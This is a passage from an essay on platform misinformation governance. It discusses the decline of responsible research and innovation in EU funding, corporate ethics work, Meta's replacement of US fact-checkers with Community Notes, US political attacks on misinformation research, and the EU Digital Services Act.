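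The European Union moved in the other direction. Its Horizon 2020 programme had set aside about €462 million for "Science with and for Society", which paid for much of the research on RRI. Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, has no equivalent programme and seldom uses the term, though it still supports ethics, gender equality, open science, citizen science and science communication. RRI had never become routine across the EU's research programmes, even when policy favoured it, so it is hard to believe that it lost its label because its ideas had become normal. The surviving themes are also the easier parts, since a project can publish its data openly and recruit volunteers without anyone asking whether it should go ahead.

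### Is ethics work in companies just for show?

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they hire ethicists and publish principles to look responsible, or to delay regulation, without changing their products. The charge could apply to the use of these frameworks too, since any platform could invite sociologists to a workshop, publicise it and launch the same tool. Members of the Bristol group worried about lending their own project respectability in this way.

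Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. They found that these employees had little authority over products and relied on personal relationships, sympathetic managers and whatever opportunities came up. The employees won changes mainly when they could present an ethical problem as a legal risk or a product defect, and other problems tended to go unaddressed.

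A misinformation tool has problems of both sorts. An ethics team could describe a 12% error rate in Spanish as a defect, and a product manager might well agree to fix it. The team would find it much harder to argue that even a perfectly accurate tool would give the company too much power over public debate.

Google's experience partly answers the charge that such workshops are only for show. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 70 workshops they ran for the company's engineering teams between 2019 and 2025. They list 24 ways such workshops can fail. For example, engineers may see no connection with their work or dismiss a facilitator who doesn't understand the technology, and junior staff may keep quiet in front of senior colleagues. This attention to failure suggests that the workshops were meant to do more than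 generate publicity.

But the teams volunteered, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they had no formal measure of outcomes. Most of these researchers work or used to work at Google. Their paper provides good evidence about how to get engineers to take an ethical discussion seriously, but almost no evidence about whether the discussion changed a product.

Both papers suggest that many of the people doing this work are sincere, but their employers may not be. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether its ethics staff can delay a profitable launch, and whether they ever have. Ahlawat and colleagues found evidence that few ethics staff have this power. They also found that regulation, or the prospect of it, gave ethics staff one of their best arguments, so these staff may be among those who most need regulation, even though they are accused of providing an alternative to it.

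### What Meta announced, and what happened next

On 7 January 2025 Meta said it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce a version of Community Notes. It had started the fact-checking programme in December 2016, after criticism of Facebook's part in that year's presidential election. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* (Watt, Montaña-Niño and Riedlinger, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified the decision by saying the programme hadn't dealt with misinformation, had stifled free speech and had led to widespread censorship. On Joe Rogan's podcast he compared the programme to George Orwell's *1984*.

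Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote the same day that one or two in every ten of the company's removals may have been mistakes. From then on, software would search for illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would usually wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Critics of automated moderation had long asked platforms to take false positives seriously, and Meta was now doing so. But Kaplan's figure was about posts that Meta had removed under its own rules. Fact-checkers' verdicts led to labels and reduced reach, not removal, so the figure was no evidence against them.

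The best public figures on the fact-checkers come from a report that Meta had to publish in the European Union. According to Watt and colleagues, Meta demoted 13,876,973 items there because of fact-checkers' ratings and reversed only 1,849 of those demotions, or about 0.01%. They take this as a sign that Meta stood by the programme's decisions. The low figure counts against claims of widespread error, but it isn't an error rate, because a reversal usually requires somebody to notice the demotion and contest it. If 2% of the demotions were wrong, that would be about 278,000 items, about 150 times the number that Meta restored.

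Watt and colleagues think Meta gave up fact-checking to win political favour. Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, said the change was probably a response to threats he had made against the company and Zuckerberg. The timing fits, but neither man's public statements can show why Meta made the change. Zuckerberg may also have disliked the programme for years.

Meta's American fact-checking programme ended in April 2025. Meta kept paying fact-checkers elsewhere, but in September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries (Begeek, *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes*, 2026). Fact-checkers there officially keep their role during the test, but Bell (2026) noted in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company was suggesting the partnership could end. The Oversight Board, which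 had already doubted that notes could serve as a main defence against misinformation, asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with them, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Meta presents Community Notes as a bigger system than fact-checking. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Both could be true, since users may write notes on many posts that fact-checkers never review. But at 3% coverage, notes had not replaced that website's work.

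Notes may also get worse if fact-checkers close. Watt and colleagues cite a study in which fact-checks were the third most common source in X's Community Notes, after Wikipedia and other posts on X. Many fact-checking organisations got much of their income from Meta, and no other funder paid on that scale. A platform that saves money by replacing fact-checkers with volunteers may remove one of the volunteers' main sources.

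In November 2026 Meta also restored Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group it had banned, to Facebook and Instagram. IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026) reported the decision alongside a rise in American measles cases. This was a separate decision, because fact-checkers had no power over bans, but Meta had become more willing in general to leave false health claims alone.

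### The free-speech case

The most detailed political attack on research into misinformation tools came before Meta's announcement. In February 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report, *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*, on NSF grants to universities and non-profits for software to detect or counter misinformation. One grant funded WiseDex, a University of Michigan project to help platforms enforce their misinformation policies on more posts. The staff quoted notes for a presentation in which the team offered to help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

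The committee argued, roughly, that the First Amendment forbids the government to suppress lawful speech, and that officials shouldn't be able to get round it by paying others to build the tools for it. It also argued that "misinformation" is a vague term, which officials and experts had applied to claims that later turned out to be plausible, such as a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and that AI can apply the same mistaken judgement to millions of posts, far more than human censors can read. In its view, citizens should be free to hear a claim and judge it for themselves.

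Much of this is reasonable. Zuckerberg wrote to the committee's chairman in August 2024 that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid, including jokes, and that the pressure was wrong. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected a lawsuit over similar pressure, but only because the plaintiffs hadn't shown they had the right to sue, and it didn't decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

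The argument is weaker against the research grants. Funding a prototype doesn't remove anybody's post, and NSF replied that it had no role in platforms' content policies. American law also lets private companies moderate as they choose. Still, the committee was asking who wants this tool, who will control it, and what happens if the experts are wrong, which are questions that RRI's proponents recommend. A review panel that included a few people who oppose moderation altogether would probably have raised these questions before the team wrote its presentation.

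Fact-checkers answer that they add speech rather than remove it. They publish an article with its evidence, anyone may dispute it, and the platform decides what to do with the post. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network also commit to non-partisanship and open methods. Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) add in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* that Meta's rules barred its partners from checking politicians' speech, which exempted the people whose words matter most in a dispute over political censorship.

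That answer is right about who made the rules, but it leaves out the effect of the verdicts. A fact-checker who rated a claim false on Facebook knew that the company would show matching posts to fewer people. Her expertise didn't give anyone the right to reduce the reach of a lawful post, and Meta never explained very well where that right came from. Critics could have asked Meta to keep the articles and labels but stop demoting posts, which would have met most of the objection.

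The next government went much further. Trump signed an order called *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order forbids federal officials to help suppress lawful speech and treats the fight against misinformation as a pretext for censorship. Watt and colleagues write that it specifically targets platforms' use of fact-checkers, but its text doesn't mention fact-checkers.

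In April 2025 NSF announced that it would no longer support research on misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It began cancelling hundreds of grants, including some on misinformation and many on diversity. NSF had once paid for social scientists to question engineers in 20 laboratories, but it was now closing down part of the field that studies moderation. A policy against funding censorship tools could have spared research on how often such tools wrongly flag people, but cancelling grants by subject makes it difficult to separate the two.

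In December 2025 Reuters reported that the State Department had sent consular staff a cable telling them to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety, and to refuse those who had taken part in censoring Americans. This conflicts with the committee's own principle, because a fact-check is lawful speech too, and a government that makes people fear for their visas if they write one is also discouraging speech it dislikes.

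### Did academic critics help to end fact-checking?

Kaplan also justified Meta's decision by writing that "Experts, like everyone else, have their own biases and perspectives," and that these had shown in what some fact-checkers chose to check and how. The first claim is common in STS, and Uscinski and Butler made the same complaint about selection in 2013. Latour had worried about this kind of resemblance twenty years before Meta's decision.

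But a resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Kaplan named no scholar, and Republican politicians had been making the same complaint for years without a theory of knowledge. The House staff built their case mostly from grant documents, presentations and emails. Watt and colleagues list Uscinski and Butler among conservative critics who equate fact-checking with censorship, but the 2013 article was mainly an attack on fact-checkers' methods. If Trump's threats explain Meta's decision, the company would presumably have found a justification regardless of what academics had written.

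Academic criticism could still have made Meta's decision easier to defend by lending credibility to the idea that fact-checkers' verdicts are just another opinion. Testing this would require internal documents from Meta or a study of how often politicians and executives cited the research. Without either, the most likely account is that critics provided some of the language used to justify the decision but did little to motivate it.

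Meta's actions also differed from what most of the critics wanted. Marres asked for more evidence about how platforms spread posts, and Neumann and colleagues asked for better service to neglected groups, but Meta adopted the part of the criticism that saved it money. Scholars can make such selective use harder by saying how large a fault is and what should replace the faulty practice. For example, someone who wants to abolish fact-checking can do much less with "a third of PolitiFact's checks gave one rating to several claims" than with "facts are constructed".

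### Law as another lever

The EU's Digital Services Act legally binds platforms, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must examine and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and free expression. They therefore have to consider the legitimate posts they suppress as well as the rumours they miss. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The act doesn't make false statements illegal or oblige platforms to employ fact-checkers.

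Several of its duties resemble the review of the imaginary tool that matches posts to fact-checks.

| Duty | What it would mean for the matching tool | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks | The platform studies who might suffer from wrong matches and how to prevent them | The platform writes the assessment itself |
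| Independent audit, every year | An outside firm checks whether the platform has met its duties | The platform chooses and pays the auditor |
| Reasons and appeals | The platform tells a nurse that it has demoted her correction of the flu rumour, and she can contest this | Few people may bother to appeal |
| Access for researchers | Approved researchers can request internal data, such as a sample of demoted posts in Spanish | The platform can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security |

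Under the rule in the third row, the imaginary platform would have broken the law by reducing a post's reach without saying so. The rule in the fourth row could matter most for the kinds of evaluation that STS and critical algorithm studies recommend. Gorwa and colleagues had to work from press releases, but since October 2025 researchers in their position have been able to apply to national regulators for platforms' internal data.

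Specific promises about fact-checking are in a separate code on disinformation, which the Commission brought under the act in 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it and which commitments to accept. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it wouldn't add fact-checks to search results or YouTube. Google was declining a voluntary commitment, although Watt and colleagues describe this as a refusal to comply with the act. X had left the code in 2023. Stremlau and colleagues describe research by Botan, who found that fact-checkers have only a marginal role under the code because the platforms carry out the commitments and hold most of the data.

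Enforcement has been most effective on transparency. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, for obstructing researchers, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and misleading users with its blue verification badges. The Commission did not rule on false content in either case. It had been investigating since December 2023 whether X's Community Notes was an effective answer to manipulation, and that part of the case was still open when it imposed the fine.

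It makes sense that transparency came first, because a regulator can show fairly easily that a company has refused data to a researcher. To show that a platform has done too little about vaccine rumours, the regulator would need to know how much harm the rumours did, how much of it a different design would have prevented and how many legitimate posts that design would have hidden. Researchers with access to the data might eventually be able to estimate all three.

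American politicians regard the act as foreign censorship. Later in December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed it, from entering the United States, along with four people from organisations that campaign against disinformation and online hate. The Commission therefore has to weigh each case against the risk of a wider dispute with the US government.

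That pressure could matter if Meta decides to replace its European fact-checkers with notes. Meta would very probably have to assess the risks first, and the Commission could demand changes or open a case if the assessment was poor. No other platform decision about misinformation comes as close to the stage gate that delayed the SPICE balloon. But unlike the SPICE researchers, Meta could go ahead while the Commission was still building its case.
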